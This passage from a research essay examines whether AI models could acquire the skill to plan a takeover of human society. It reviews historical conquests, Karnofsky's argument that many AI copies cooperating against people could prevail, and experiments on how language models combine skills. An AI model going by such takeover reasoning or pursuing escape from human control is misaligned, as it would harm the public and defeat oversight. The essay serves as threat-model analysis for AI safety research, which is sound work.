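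The strongest evidence for recombination comes from what Cortés did after the standard method, governing through a captive emperor, failed. In 1520 the people of Tenochtitlán rebelled, Montezuma died, and the Spaniards fought their way out of the city with heavy losses. Cortés then built a wider coalition of discontented cities and attacked the island capital with an army and 13 boats. Each step was familiar, but the earlier method had not required a siege across a lake. Robert Clive's conquest of Bengal may be a clearer case. In 1757 he won the battle of Plassey after persuading the commander of the local ruler's army to change sides, and by 1765 his employer, the East India Company, had the right to collect the province's taxes. Bribery, battle and tax collection were all old skills, but a trading company had rarely combined them on such a scale.

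These cases support premise 6, that models can combine familiar parts in new ways, less than they first seem to. Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' cunning to experience. He accepts that an AI would presumably have no experience of takeover, but suggests that greater intelligence might give it the same benefits. The conquests can't test that suggestion, because the conquerors did have experience.

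The Spanish conquests do weaken the scarcity argument in another way, though. Methods that Spaniards had learned on small Atlantic islands worked against empires of millions that they barely understood. Examples may therefore be useful for a task they only loosely resemble, in which case premise 1 does less to rule out takeover skill. A model has also read about Cortés, Pizarro and their failed imitators, whereas a Spanish captain knew only a few expeditions at first hand.

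### One planning skill or many?

The Spaniards' long failure against nomads is a reason not to treat planning as a single skill. If their success elsewhere had come from a general talent for strategy, they should have done better against peoples without a central ruler. Terrain and the horses their opponents acquired surely explain some of the difference, but the Spaniards also seem to have been much better at conquering peoples with a central ruler than at conquest in general.

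Searching for a sequence of steps can be one general skill. Classical planning programs search the same way in every puzzle, and the best of them did just as well when the names in the puzzles were disguised. But these programs start from a complete list of actions and their effects, and no general procedure supplies that list for a society. The list would have to cover matters as different as how long a bridge takes to repair and how a frightened official will react to a threat.

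This division helps the recombination argument in one respect, because wide reading is a good way to learn the effects of many kinds of action, and a language model has read far more widely than any person. But the scarcity argument still applies to effects that nobody has observed, such as how an army would respond to orders from an AI. A model could search perfectly and still choose a bad plan if its beliefs about those effects were wrong.

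A group of models might plan well across subjects even if no single model does. Cotra mentions a proposal by the researcher Eric Drexler in which many specialised models share the planning, each planning well only in its own field. Drexler's proposal concerns useful AI services, not takeover. Carlsmith notes that dividing up an agent like this might make it safer, but that his conditions would still apply to the whole agent. The question of composition would then be whether the harness or the models themselves could combine the specialists' results.

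### Numbers and practice

Some people expect that AIs could take over without exceptional planning. Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could prevail because there would be so many of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. If a company trained the first human-level AI around 2036, he calculates, the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to pay for more copies.

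Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AIs, so no single system could dominate. He replies that a balance of power between the owners wouldn't help if the AIs preferred to cooperate with each other against people, which he assumes for the purposes of the essay. He concedes that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off servers, but doubts that this would stop a large population of them.

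His argument differs from the recombination argument in that an ordinary plan might be enough for a side with overwhelming numbers and resources. He still assumes that each AI can plan about as well as a person. If gaps in their training made models particularly bad at takeover, every copy would have the same weakness. A thousand copies of one model may therefore all overlook a mistake that a thousand human officers, with their different backgrounds, may catch. Coordinating the work of hundreds of millions of workers is also a planning problem in itself.

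Others expect the skill to come from practice. The programs that learned StarCraft and Dota became strong mainly by playing far more games than any person could, and didn't need books on strategy. This extends Erich's point about the ingredients of takeover. If companies train models to run whole businesses over several months, the models will also practise combining those ingredients before any takeover. This argument counts against premise 3 even if models are poor at combining things they have only read about. It also fits the history of the conquistadors better than the recombination argument does.

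What developers reward limits what a model learns from practice. The game-playing programs Cotra describes became experts only at their own games, and a model that practises running companies gets used to police who don't treat it as an enemy. In Cotra's scenario, trainers may also penalise the model, Alex, for business advice that is illegal or immoral. Those penalties would discourage Alex from proposing such plans, but wouldn't necessarily remove the bargaining and organising skills needed to carry them out.

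## Whether models combine skills never shown together

Premise 6 of the recombination argument is that models can combine familiar skills in ways they never saw in training. Training a model to run companies would give it practice at combining skills, so the clearest evidence comes from models that nobody has yet trained on combinations.

### Text as a mixture of skills

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) offers an explanation for why a model would learn to handle groups of skills it has never seen, which the number of possible combinations doesn't explain.

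They treat each short piece of text as a random mixture of skills, say five from a very long list, and assume that a reader needs all five to understand it. In one of their examples, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". To work out who feared violence, a reader has to interpret the pronoun, follow the word "because" and know something about councils and demonstrations.

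A multiple-choice question can test whether a model has understood a sentence. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," people are certain that "they" means the councilmen, so a model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability has not fully understood it. The same misunderstanding will often make the model worse at predicting nearby words. Arora and Goyal therefore assume that a model's error on such questions closely tracks the avoidable part of its error in predicting words.

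Prediction error falls in a regular way as models grow. For one family of models, the average error is

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the amount of training text. The 1.61 never goes away, because people could continue most sentences in several ways. The other two terms are the avoidable error, and they fall by roughly half when N and D both grow tenfold.

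A model with a low average error could still lack some skills, since its mistakes could all fall on texts that need those skills. But if the skills each text needs are randomly chosen, a result from the mathematics of random networks shows that most skills can have only somewhat more than their share of the errors, whichever texts the model gets wrong.

The argument extends from single skills to pairs. Suppose a small model makes mistakes on 10 percent of texts and a larger one on 5 percent. If the texts are joined two at a time, the larger model goes wrong on about 10 percent of the double texts, because a mistake in either half counts. A double text with ten random skills also contains five random pairs of skills, so the larger model is about as good at pairs as the small model was at single skills. A tenfold increase in both size and data roughly doubles the number of skills a model can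 combine equally well, and another tenfold increase takes it from pairs to groups of four.

This rate is a minimum, and real models could improve faster. At the minimum rate, though, composing a long plan would take far more computing power. Each doubling of the number of skills combined requires a tenfold increase in both model size and data, which takes about a hundred times as much computing power. Going from groups of five skills to groups of forty requires three doublings, or about a million times as much.

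### Where a plan departs from the theory

Arora and Goyal test the model on text from the same source as its training text, and they note that their measure of competence doesn't cover other kinds of text. A takeover plan would be a new kind of text, though it might resemble a military campaign plan closely enough for some skill to carry over. We can't determine from the theory how much would.

The guarantee also covers most groups of skills rather than any particular group, so a model that handles 95 percent of groups could still fail at the one a takeover requires. The multiple-choice questions test whether the model understands an existing text, which is usually easier than writing one.

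Arora and Goyal deliberately avoid defining what it means to combine skills, which makes their theory very general. But the theory also leaves out the order in which a text uses its skills, and in a plan the result of one step often determines what the next step has to do.

### The Skill-Mix test

*SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a writing test. It uses 101 language skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (reasoning from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"). It also uses 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. A program picks a topic and some skills at random, and the model has to write a short text on the topic that illustrates all of those skills. The limit is one sentence fewer than the number of skills, so a model has four sentences to show five skills.

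In one task, GPT-4 had to write a passage about duelling that showed self-serving bias, metaphor, everyday physics and statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is true of most members of a group). It wrote as a boastful duellist who said victory was as certain as an object's fall and defeat was "only possible due to an uneven battlefield, not my inadequacy". The first version was a sentence too long, and GPT-4 shortened it when the researchers had it check its answer. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average to complete tasks with four skills.

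GPT-4 also graded the results below. It gave one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the limit. The researchers spot-checked the grades and noticed that GPT models tended to favour their own family slightly. For each of 100 combinations, GPT-4 wrote three texts and only the best counted. The table shows the share of combinations that earned full marks on the test and on two stricter versions of it.

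| Skills | Standard test | No credit if the text names the skill | Also without the 17 most common skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 91% | 95% |
| 3 | 68% | 63% | 66% |
| 4 | 52% | 45% | 48% |
| 5 | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| 6 | 29% | 19% | 8% |

There are about 79 million ways to choose five skills from 101. With 100 topics, that makes about 7.9 billion possible tasks. This doesn't quite prove that most of the tasks were new to GPT-4, because a large training set can contain tens of billions of sentences. Whether they were new also depends on how rare the skills are.

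Yu and colleagues estimated how many of the test's skill combinations GPT-4 could have seen in training. They used a public collection of web text because GPT-4's training data is secret. After they removed the 17 common skills, the average skill appeared in at most 1.44 percent of the text and the average topic in at most 0.22 percent. For a task that combines five skills and one topic, the expected number of examples in 50 billion sentences is at most 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion, or about 0.07. The training data could therefore have covered at most about 7 percent of the tasks, while GPT-4 succeeded at 12 percent. Even if GPT-4 succeeded at every task the data covered, more than a third of its successes were new combinations. With six skills, the data could have covered at most 0.1 percent of the tasks and GPT-4 succeeded at 8 percent, so nearly all of its successes were new combinations.

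The estimate assumes that skills appear in text independently of each other, which the researchers checked only for pairs. Groups of skills that tend to occur together would be more common than estimated. But the margin for six skills is so wide that this probably doesn't change the conclusion. GPT-4 could sometimes combine skills in ways it had never seen, which supports a modest form of premise 6.

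Later researchers have used Skill-Mix mainly to study small models, so their papers give no scores for the strongest newer models. For example, *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) used GPT-5 to grade the test and write training answers, but tested a model with only 3 billion parameters. Models have improved so much since 2023 that the best would probably match or beat GPT-4's 36 percent on five skills.

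Small models are much better at using single skills than at combining them. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, a 13-billion-parameter model, on texts that each showed a single skill. Its success rate on single skills rose from 46 to 88 percent. If it had then succeeded at each skill 88 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would have shown all three skills in a group about 68 percent of the time. It earned full marks only 5 percent of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from the length limit, which allowed one sentence for a single skill but only two for three skills.

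### Side by side or one after another

A Skill-Mix text is closer to a list than to a plan, because its five skills all contribute to the final text but don't build on each other. They constrain each other a little, since they have to share four sentences, but a writer can usually change the metaphor without changing the syllogism. In the convoy to the besieged city, by contrast, a change of road affected every later step.

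Mistakes also matter less in Skill-Mix than in the convoy plan, which one outdated number was enough to ruin. On the standard test with five skills, GPT-4 showed 86 percent of the skills on average, so many of its failures were probably decent paragraphs missing one skill.

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested models on problems whose steps depend on earlier ones: long multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a puzzle about picking numbers from a list to get the highest total without picking two adjacent numbers. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed at larger ones, even after training on examples that showed every step.

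Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of each problem to calculations from their training data and had not learned the general method. For example, when multiplying, models sometimes got the middle digits of the answer wrong but the first and last digits right, which depend mostly on a few digits of the original numbers. Mistakes in early steps also caused mistakes in later ones.

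This was a good description of models in 2023. The suggestion that such models might be inherently limited at long chains of steps now looks weaker, because Gemini 3.1 Pro later succeeded on planning puzzles in which each action has to fit the situation that earlier actions created. But by then developers had trained models heavily on working through long problems, so we can't infer from this success what a model can do without such practice.

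### Skills that work alone and fail together

Some of the most discouraging evidence for premise 6 comes from *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), a study of skills that small models learned separately. To teach each skill, the researchers left the model unchanged and adjusted a block of 20 artificial "words" placed before the input. For example, one block makes the model move the first digit of a number to the end, which turns 26647378 into 66473782. Another makes it swap neighbouring digits, which turns 66473782 into 66747328. In a second set of tasks, each skill is an edit to a name or a total in a record.

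When the researchers put two blocks before the input in a single call, average accuracy was at most 7.6 percent in all seven set-ups. With two calls, it rose to between 88.2 and 100 percent. In the first call, the model applied the first skill and wrote out the result. In the second, it received that result with only the second block before it. Two calls also use more computation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the written result. Larger models didn't solve the problem within the range tested. On the digit tasks, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, got 6.4 percent right in one call, and the largest, with 7 billion, got 0.9 percent.

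In two of the models, the researchers also retrained each skill beside a fixed block for its partner. Median accuracy on the practised pairs reached 98.0 percent in one model and 95.3 percent in the other. They then replaced the partner with a block that had learned the same operation in a separate round of training. Every replacement was at least 90 percent accurate on its own, yet median accuracy on the pairs fell to 12.7 and 0.5 percent. The retrained skill seems to have adapted to one particular version of its partner.

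The same researchers found two cases in which skills combined much better. New digit skills worked well with older operations that the model already knew and had seen beside the new skill during its training, with a median accuracy of 100 percent in either order. Written instructions with worked examples also did better than the artificial blocks. With the largest model, instructions for two skills in one call came close to the two-call result on 16 of the 18 pairs that edited different fields of a record, but fell clearly short on all six pairs in which the order of the edits mattered, such as doubling a number and adding ten. These models could often do two unrelated tasks at once but had much more trouble when one task depended on the other.

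Berthon and colleagues had reported a more hopeful result with the same kind of block. They trained two digit skills separately, each alongside various familiar skills, and found that the two worked together without joint training. They got a similar result on Skill-Mix with modus ponens and statistical syllogism. *When Skills Fail to Compose* reports a repeat of the digit experiment in which accuracy ranged from 44.0 to 89.8 percent in one order but only from 12.5 to 13.6 percent in the other. Averaging over both orders had hidden most of the failure in the second.

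Another finding by Berthon and colleagues fits premise 1 of the scarcity argument. They asked several open models to carry out the logical operation XOR after seeing three examples, and accuracy rose substantially when the prompt named the operation. Naming a related operation, XNOR, didn't help. People write "XOR" about 15 times as often as "XNOR", so models may call up skills that people often name more readily than skills people rarely name.

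We can't infer much from these experiments about how often a frontier model would fail. The researchers added the artificial blocks to a model that never adjusted to them. A frontier model learns logistics and bargaining in the same training, often from the same books, such as histories of sieges, so its skills are probably more like the older operations that combined well. Frontier models are also much larger than 7 billion parameters and can write a chain of thought, which the study of failed combinations didn't test.

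The experiments do show that good scores on the parts can coexist with almost total failure on the whole.

### Examples in the prompt

A written intermediate result helps only if the model then applies the right skill to it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, using 12 open models and simple operations on words. In one task, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign means "swap the two words". The models already knew about opposites but had to learn the symbols from examples in the prompt. Some examples showed one operation and others showed both. The models then had to perform both operations together.

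More examples of the combined task helped the models, but more examples of the single operations usually made them worse. One model's accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points when the number of examples of each single operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often copied whichever kind of example was most common and carried out one operation instead of two.

Examples that spelled out the intermediate step didn't reliably fix this. Given "Grow Respect" and both symbols, one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as its first step. It should then have only swapped the words, but it also took their opposites again and wrote "Respect Grow".

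Labels were more reliable. The researchers numbered the steps in every example and put question marks where an example of a single operation had no entry, which shows the model where each operation belongs in the combined task. The table gives average accuracy for four of the larger models when given 30 examples of each single operation and two of the combination.

| Model | Answers only | Steps written out | Steps written out and labelled |
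|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 80.8% | 77.6% | 87.2% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2% | 77.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 92.2% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-distilled 70B | 71.3% | 85.9% | 88.7% |

The two newest models in the table improved a lot with written steps even without labels, so the problem may already have been shrinking. Liu and colleagues didn't test the most powerful models of the time, such as GPT-5, or tasks as complex as the ones people give AI assistants.

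The prompts do resemble the written record on takeover in one way, since both contain a great deal of material on each skill and almost none on the combination. If models react to that imbalance as the tested models did, they would tend to write a good supply plan or a good negotiating plan but neglect how the two connect. A person could correct this by telling the model which skill to use at each step, but only if they already knew the outline of the plan.

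### A new task through familiar steps

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how a model might do a task that was absent from its training. In this theory, the model uses examples in the prompt to identify the right task among those it has learned. No number of examples would let it identify a task it hasn't learned. But it may still be able to do that task as a series of familiar steps, because each step only requires it to identify something it has learned.

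Errors still add up over the steps, much as in the limit He and colleagues derived. More examples make the model less likely to mistake one step for another, but they don't remove the error from a step it performs badly. Breaking a task into smaller steps can make each one easier to recognise, but a single weak step can still account for most of the total error.

The researchers illustrated this by having a 3-billion-parameter model add seven-digit numbers. One plan used only operations they had trained the model to do, such as adding six-digit numbers and multiplying by ten. A second plan's intermediate steps included seven-digit additions, which the model couldn't do reliably. The model did worse with this plan than when it answered directly.

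Tong and colleagues study how well a model carries out a plan it is given, and leave open how it would find one. Since no text describes how to divide an AI takeover into familiar steps, a model would have to work out the steps itself. The addition experiment suggests that dividing a task badly can be worse than not dividing it at all.

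## What training and software add to composition

Someone who has organised weddings for years could probably organise a conference, because much of the work in both is making the venue, the caterers and the timetable fit together. If models can similarly learn to combine skills in one subject and then do it in another, practice at running a company could help them plan a takeover that no text describes. But if every new kind of combination needs its own practice, premise 3 of the scarcity argument, that developers don't train models to take over societies, matters much more.

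### Practising on two and three skills

Zhao and colleagues found early evidence that models can learn a general ability to combine skills. In 2024 they had GPT-4 write almost 14,000 short texts, each showing one, two or three of the Skill-Mix language skills, and trained LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on them. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. The researchers then tested the model on combinations of other skills, such as logic and common sense, which it had practised only one at a time. The table shows how often it earned full marks.

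| Skills per training text | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| One | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| One or two | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| One, two or three | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

Practice with pairs of skills made the model much better at combining three, even though the pairs came from different categories of skill than the groups of three. Practice with single skills did not help much. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the model had learned a "meta-skill" of combining. The model also learned more efficiently from texts with more skills. A set of 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which showed three skills, worked better than 10,000 texts with only one or two.

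The improvement shrank quickly as the number of skills to combine grew. With five skills, the model still almost never earned full marks, although the average share of skills it showed rose from 43 to 60 percent. Because Skill-Mix puts skills side by side, some of what the model learned may have been how to fit several devices into a few sentences.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested dependent steps with 25 functions that each change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or repeated letters. The functions had names like "func_16", so a model couldn't guess from the names what they did. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters first learned each function separately. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train it further on either single functions or pairs in which the second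 function works on the first one's output. Finally, they tested it on functions they had left out of the reinforcement learning.

The model that practised single functions got about 90 percent of them right but almost no groups of three. Reinforcement learning on pairs raised its accuracy on groups of three from 5 to about 30 percent, and on groups of four from 1 to 15 percent. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate its own correct answers to pairs, its accuracy on groups of three improved by less than one percentage point. Before reinforcement learning on pairs, the model ignored the combination in more than half of its answers to groups of three. Afterwards it never did, and most of its remaining mistakes were slips within a single function.

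Some of this ability carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target (for example, 95 + 18 − 14 = 99). A model that knew the puzzle's basic operations solved about 17 percent of the three-number puzzles, and 35 percent after practice at combining string functions. A model with the same string practice but without the basic operations failed completely. With four numbers, even the best model solved only about 6 percent.

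Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a different result and noted the tension between the two. They used an arithmetic with only 11 numbers, whose names they scrambled for each problem. A smaller model, from the Qwen family, learned from worked examples and then practised, through reinforcement learning, on chains of problems in which each answer feeds into the next. This practice substantially improved its performance on chains of three to five problems if the worked examples had included chains of two, but brought no improvement if they hadn't, even though the model could solve the problems one at a time.

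| | String functions | Scrambled arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 8 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Learned beforehand | Single functions | Single problems of two to five steps |
| Combinations in reinforcement learning | Pairs | Chains of three to five problems |
| Possible answers | Any string | 11 |
| Outcome | Large gains on groups of three and four | No gain unless worked examples of two-problem chains came first |

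The most likely explanation is that the arithmetic model started with combinations that were too hard for it. In both experiments, the model tried each problem several times and could learn nothing from a problem if every attempt failed. Yuan and colleagues allowed 16 attempts per problem. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 56 percent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. For a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is about 0.16 percent. The string model could often solve a pair given enough attempts, so it had successes to learn from.

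*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tests this explanation with three small models, measuring separately whether a model can carry out each step and whether it ever produces a complete solution. Some models that carried out every step reliably still didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of combined examples was enough to produce occasional successes, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

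There are only 11 possible answers, which complicates this account. A model that guesses will be right about one time in eleven, so the arithmetic model probably did earn some rewards. But rewarding a lucky guess doesn't teach the model how to link two problems, so Qu recommends checking some of the successful attempts for sound reasoning.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, give a mathematical version of the same point. Suppose a model makes some useful move, such as passing an earlier result to a later step, in a share p of its attempts. Its success rate is a with the move, b without it and r overall. Among the successful attempts, the share that contain the move is then higher than p by

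p(1 − p)(a − b)/r

If a model makes a particular move in 1 percent of its attempts, and succeeds 50 percent of the time with the move but 1 percent of the time without it, about 34 percent of its successes contain the move. Training on those successes will make the move much more common. If the model never makes the move, none of its successes will contain it, however useful it would have been.

Reinforcement learning may need only a rare success to build on. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a model first learned simple rules for rewriting symbols. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, it solved problems that it had rarely solved before this training, even with far more attempts.

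Kong and colleagues also left one skill out of reinforcement learning and then tried to make up for the omission. Practice with that skill alone didn't help, but combined examples that used it did. This is hard to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' success on functions left out of reinforcement learning, especially since both groups used string functions. The results may differ only in degree, because a score of 30 percent on groups of three still leaves plenty of room for practice with the particular functions to help.

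Both sides of the dispute found that practice with single skills wasn't enough. Sun and colleagues found much the same in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on two separate skills, their models often scored above 69 percent on each but struggled with problems that needed both.

### Single operations and combined tasks

He and colleagues compared the two kinds of practice directly, using common data structures such as lists. A single task is to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3]. Positions start at zero, so the answer is [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. One copy of a 4-billion-parameter model practised single operations, and another practised combined tasks for the same number of training steps. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems went up to 30.

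Practice with combined tasks improved performance on them and mostly kept or improved performance on single operations. Practice with single operations carried over much less, and the gap widened at each of the three levels of the dependency graph:

- **One operation repeated.** Single-operation practice brought marginal gains on combined tasks.
- **Insertions and deletions mixed.** It brought little or no gain, and two models from other families showed the same pattern.
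- **Branches that merge.** The task was to build a segment tree, in which each entry summarises the entries below it. Every version of the model was nearly perfect on the single steps. The version that had practised only those steps soon fell to almost zero on the whole task as problems got longer. The version with combined practice did much better, but it also got sharply worse on longer problems.

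According to He et al., training on single operations transfers poorly to combined tasks because errors compound and the intermediate states are unfamiliar, such as a tree that a series of insertions has left very lopsided. Transfer from combined tasks to single operations is easier. If the model can't recover from a mistake in the first step, every such mistake ruins the whole task, so a model that fails 5 percent of combined tasks can fail at most 5 percent of their first steps.

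Combined practice still helped when the trees had different shapes from those in training, but it helped only modestly when a task needed a new skill, such as handling data with several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a formal problem. So the model had become better at combining familiar operations, but this did little to make up for a missing one.

In a small trial with more practical tasks, the same model had to turn users' requests into calls to software functions. Practice on requests that needed one call didn't prepare it well for requests that needed several, while practice on requests that needed several prepared it for both. He and colleagues excluded models that already had heavy training in reasoning. Frontier models have had much practice combining skills in mathematics and programming, so they may benefit more from learning new single skills than the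 tested models did.

The order in which a model has to make decisions also matters. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers. The models learned to produce forms of expression that the researchers had removed from the training puzzles, such as A/B + C, and could solve many longer puzzles. They had most trouble with expressions like A/(B − C/D), where the model has to choose the first division before it writes the complicated part. When the smallest model divided a single number by a complicated expression, 61 percent of its answers were right, compared with 77 percent when the complicated part came first and 88 percent when both sides were equally simple. The differences were smaller for the largest model, which got 80, 83 and 91 percent right.

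Plans often require this kind of early commitment. A relief agency may have to agree on the length of a truce before it knows how many trucks it can find.

Developers can easily produce practice problems that combine simpler ones in subjects where a computer can check the answers. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) linked existing mathematics problems so that a model must solve one to get a number it needs for the next. For example, the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3 add up to 7, and the next problem uses a number that is 6 less than that sum. They made about 199,000 linked pairs from 12,000 problems. Models trained on the pairs averaged 3.3 to 10.5 percentage points higher across six tests than models trained on the original problems. The largest gain, for the 30-billion-parameter model, may partly reflect a poor comparison run, because that model scored lower than the 14-billion-parameter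 one when both were trained on the original problems.

Some of the benefit probably came from the linked problems being harder, rather than from composition itself. During ordinary training of the smallest model, about three quarters of the original problems became so easy that it could learn nothing more from them, and linking them made them hard again. But Xu and colleagues also found that linking physics problems to mathematics problems worked better than training on both kinds separately, which suggests that the models learned something from the links themselves.

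### Software that keeps each step familiar

A harness can avoid some of these problems by changing what the model sees. Many harnesses show the model the full history of a job at every step, so its input becomes longer and less like anything in its training. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies an alternative called a recursive language model. The harness keeps the long material in a separate store, and the main model writes a short program that cuts the material into pieces, sends each piece to a new model call and combines the answers.

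Suppose a program has to count how many questions in a very long list are about places. It sends a language model a few lines at a time to label, then adds up the labels. A list eight times as long needs more calls, but the program stays the same and each call still contains a short, ordinary question. This extends the earlier finding that two separate calls could combine skills that a model failed to combine in one.

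Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With the recursive harness, scores on the long versions rose roughly in step with scores in training. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. Skills learned with the harness also carried over to other subjects. For example, after the model practised finding texts with similar writing styles, it got better at finding similar mathematics problems.

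The researchers chose these tasks because they shared an underlying structure. A program that searches for similar essays can also search for similar equations if each call specifies what to compare. When Zhang and colleagues tried eight harder sets of tasks that didn't directly share the structure of the training tasks, the gains were smaller. The 30-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 15.3 to 22.3, and a stronger 27-billion-parameter model's rose only from 46.1 to 48.5.

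To improve the stronger model further, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 separate examples of each kind of task. Opus worked out a method for each and built artificial practice tasks that the same method would solve. Training the stronger model on solutions to those tasks raised its average score to 58.5. So a model can find the hidden structure of a new task, at least when it has real examples to study, but nobody could give it real examples of an AI takeover.

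The same researchers also tested whether a model could carry out several learned methods in a row. They gave it chains of four tasks, each of which it had to solve to unlock the next. The model solved the tasks 97.5 percent of the time when given them separately, so it would have finished about 90 percent of the chains if its errors were independent, but it finished 55.2 percent. Advising the model to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered this to 47.2 percent, but training it to do so raised it to 77.5 percent. These chains were easier to divide than most plans, because each answer only unlocked the next task and didn't change what a good solution to it would be.

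### What practice in business and games might teach

Companies have good reason to train models on business tasks that combine strategy, logistics and negotiation. Strategy games also give models practice at combining several such skills, and a computer can score the results. Any skill at planning a takeover would have to carry over from training like this.

Zhao and Yuan's results suggest that a model that has learned to fit budgets, suppliers and contracts together should also become better at combining other skills, including some it knows only from reading. In their experiments, though, the benefit was much larger for small combinations than for slightly bigger ones. If strategic planning is similar, practice in business would improve a short plan for an unfamiliar goal much more than a plan with hundreds of connected steps.

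If the explanation that reconciles Yuan with Krishnamurthy is right, a developer couldn't teach a model strategic planning just by setting it large problems and rewarding success. The model would first need worked examples, or problems small enough for it to solve sometimes. Business has plenty of both. A model can run a simulated shop before it runs a simulated supermarket chain, but it can't work its way up through small takeovers in the same way.

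He's experiments suggest that practice in business would carry over best to the parts of a takeover that use the same operations, plausibly hiring, budgeting and bargaining. Business probably doesn't require controlling people who reject a new ruler, so practice at combining business operations may help little with that. A model might learn it elsewhere, such as from histories of occupation, but would then have to combine it with the other operations.

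Under the assumptions of Kong and colleagues' theory, a model can handle a new combination if each of the necessary connections appeared somewhere in its training, even if they never all appeared together. A model could learn from business how a sales forecast limits hiring, and from war games how supplies limit an army's movements. A takeover plan might need few entirely new connections, which would favour the recombination argument. But some connections, such as the effect of an AI's orders on soldiers' loyalty, have no real examples.

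How well the harness results apply to a takeover plan depends on whether the plan has the same underlying structure as tasks that models already practise. Erich's comparison with running a multinational corporation implies that much of the plan does. For example, separate model calls could research suppliers for a company or for almost any other large organisation. However, the recursive harness did best when the pieces of a job hardly affected each other, and none of its tests included an opponent whose moves could change every piece.

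Researchers could test some of these predictions without asking a model to plan a takeover. For example, they could train a model on business planning and measure how much it improves at planning disaster relief, which also involves budgets and suppliers but adds washed-out roads and frightened crowds.

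## Whether scattered texts can stand in for a missing one

A good handbook on disaster relief covers a whole operation, from the first survey of the roads to the last delivery. No book does that for an AI takeover. A model would have to draw the useful knowledge from separate documents that don't cite each other. For example, a history of a siege may record how long a city's grain lasted, and a textbook on bargaining may explain why people concede just before a deadline. For the recombination argument to hold, a model must connect facts like these and not only skills.

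Out-of-context reasoning is when a model draws a conclusion from facts that it learned in training and that are not in the prompt. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) traces the term to a 2023 paper by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. When they later prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training data included no sample answers from Pangolin.

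If models can reliably connect many facts at once, the lack of any text on AI takeover matters much less. Otherwise, a model may know every fact a plan needs and still never put them together.

### A city identified from distances

If a developer deletes every document that states a dangerous fact, a model might still work out the fact from hints in the documents that remain. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested this with harmless facts. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 extra training on thousands of statements about cities identified only by number, such as that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. No statement gave a city's real name or its distance from anywhere less than 2,000 km away. The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, without giving any distances in the prompt or letting it write out its reasoning first.

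City 50337 was Paris. Across five hidden cities, the model named the city correctly 56 percent of the time on average. It could also use what it had worked out. When asked to pick a food eaten in the hidden city, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, it gave the right answer an average probability of 57 percent.

The experiment was one of five:

| Task | What the training examples contained | What GPT-3.5 had to work out | Result |
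|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions between a hidden place and known cities | Which city it was | Right name 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single tosses of a biased coin | How biased the coin was | Low accuracy, but 22 of 24 trained models leaned the right way |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a hidden rule | The rule, such as "add 14" | Usually right on simple rules, weak on more complex ones |
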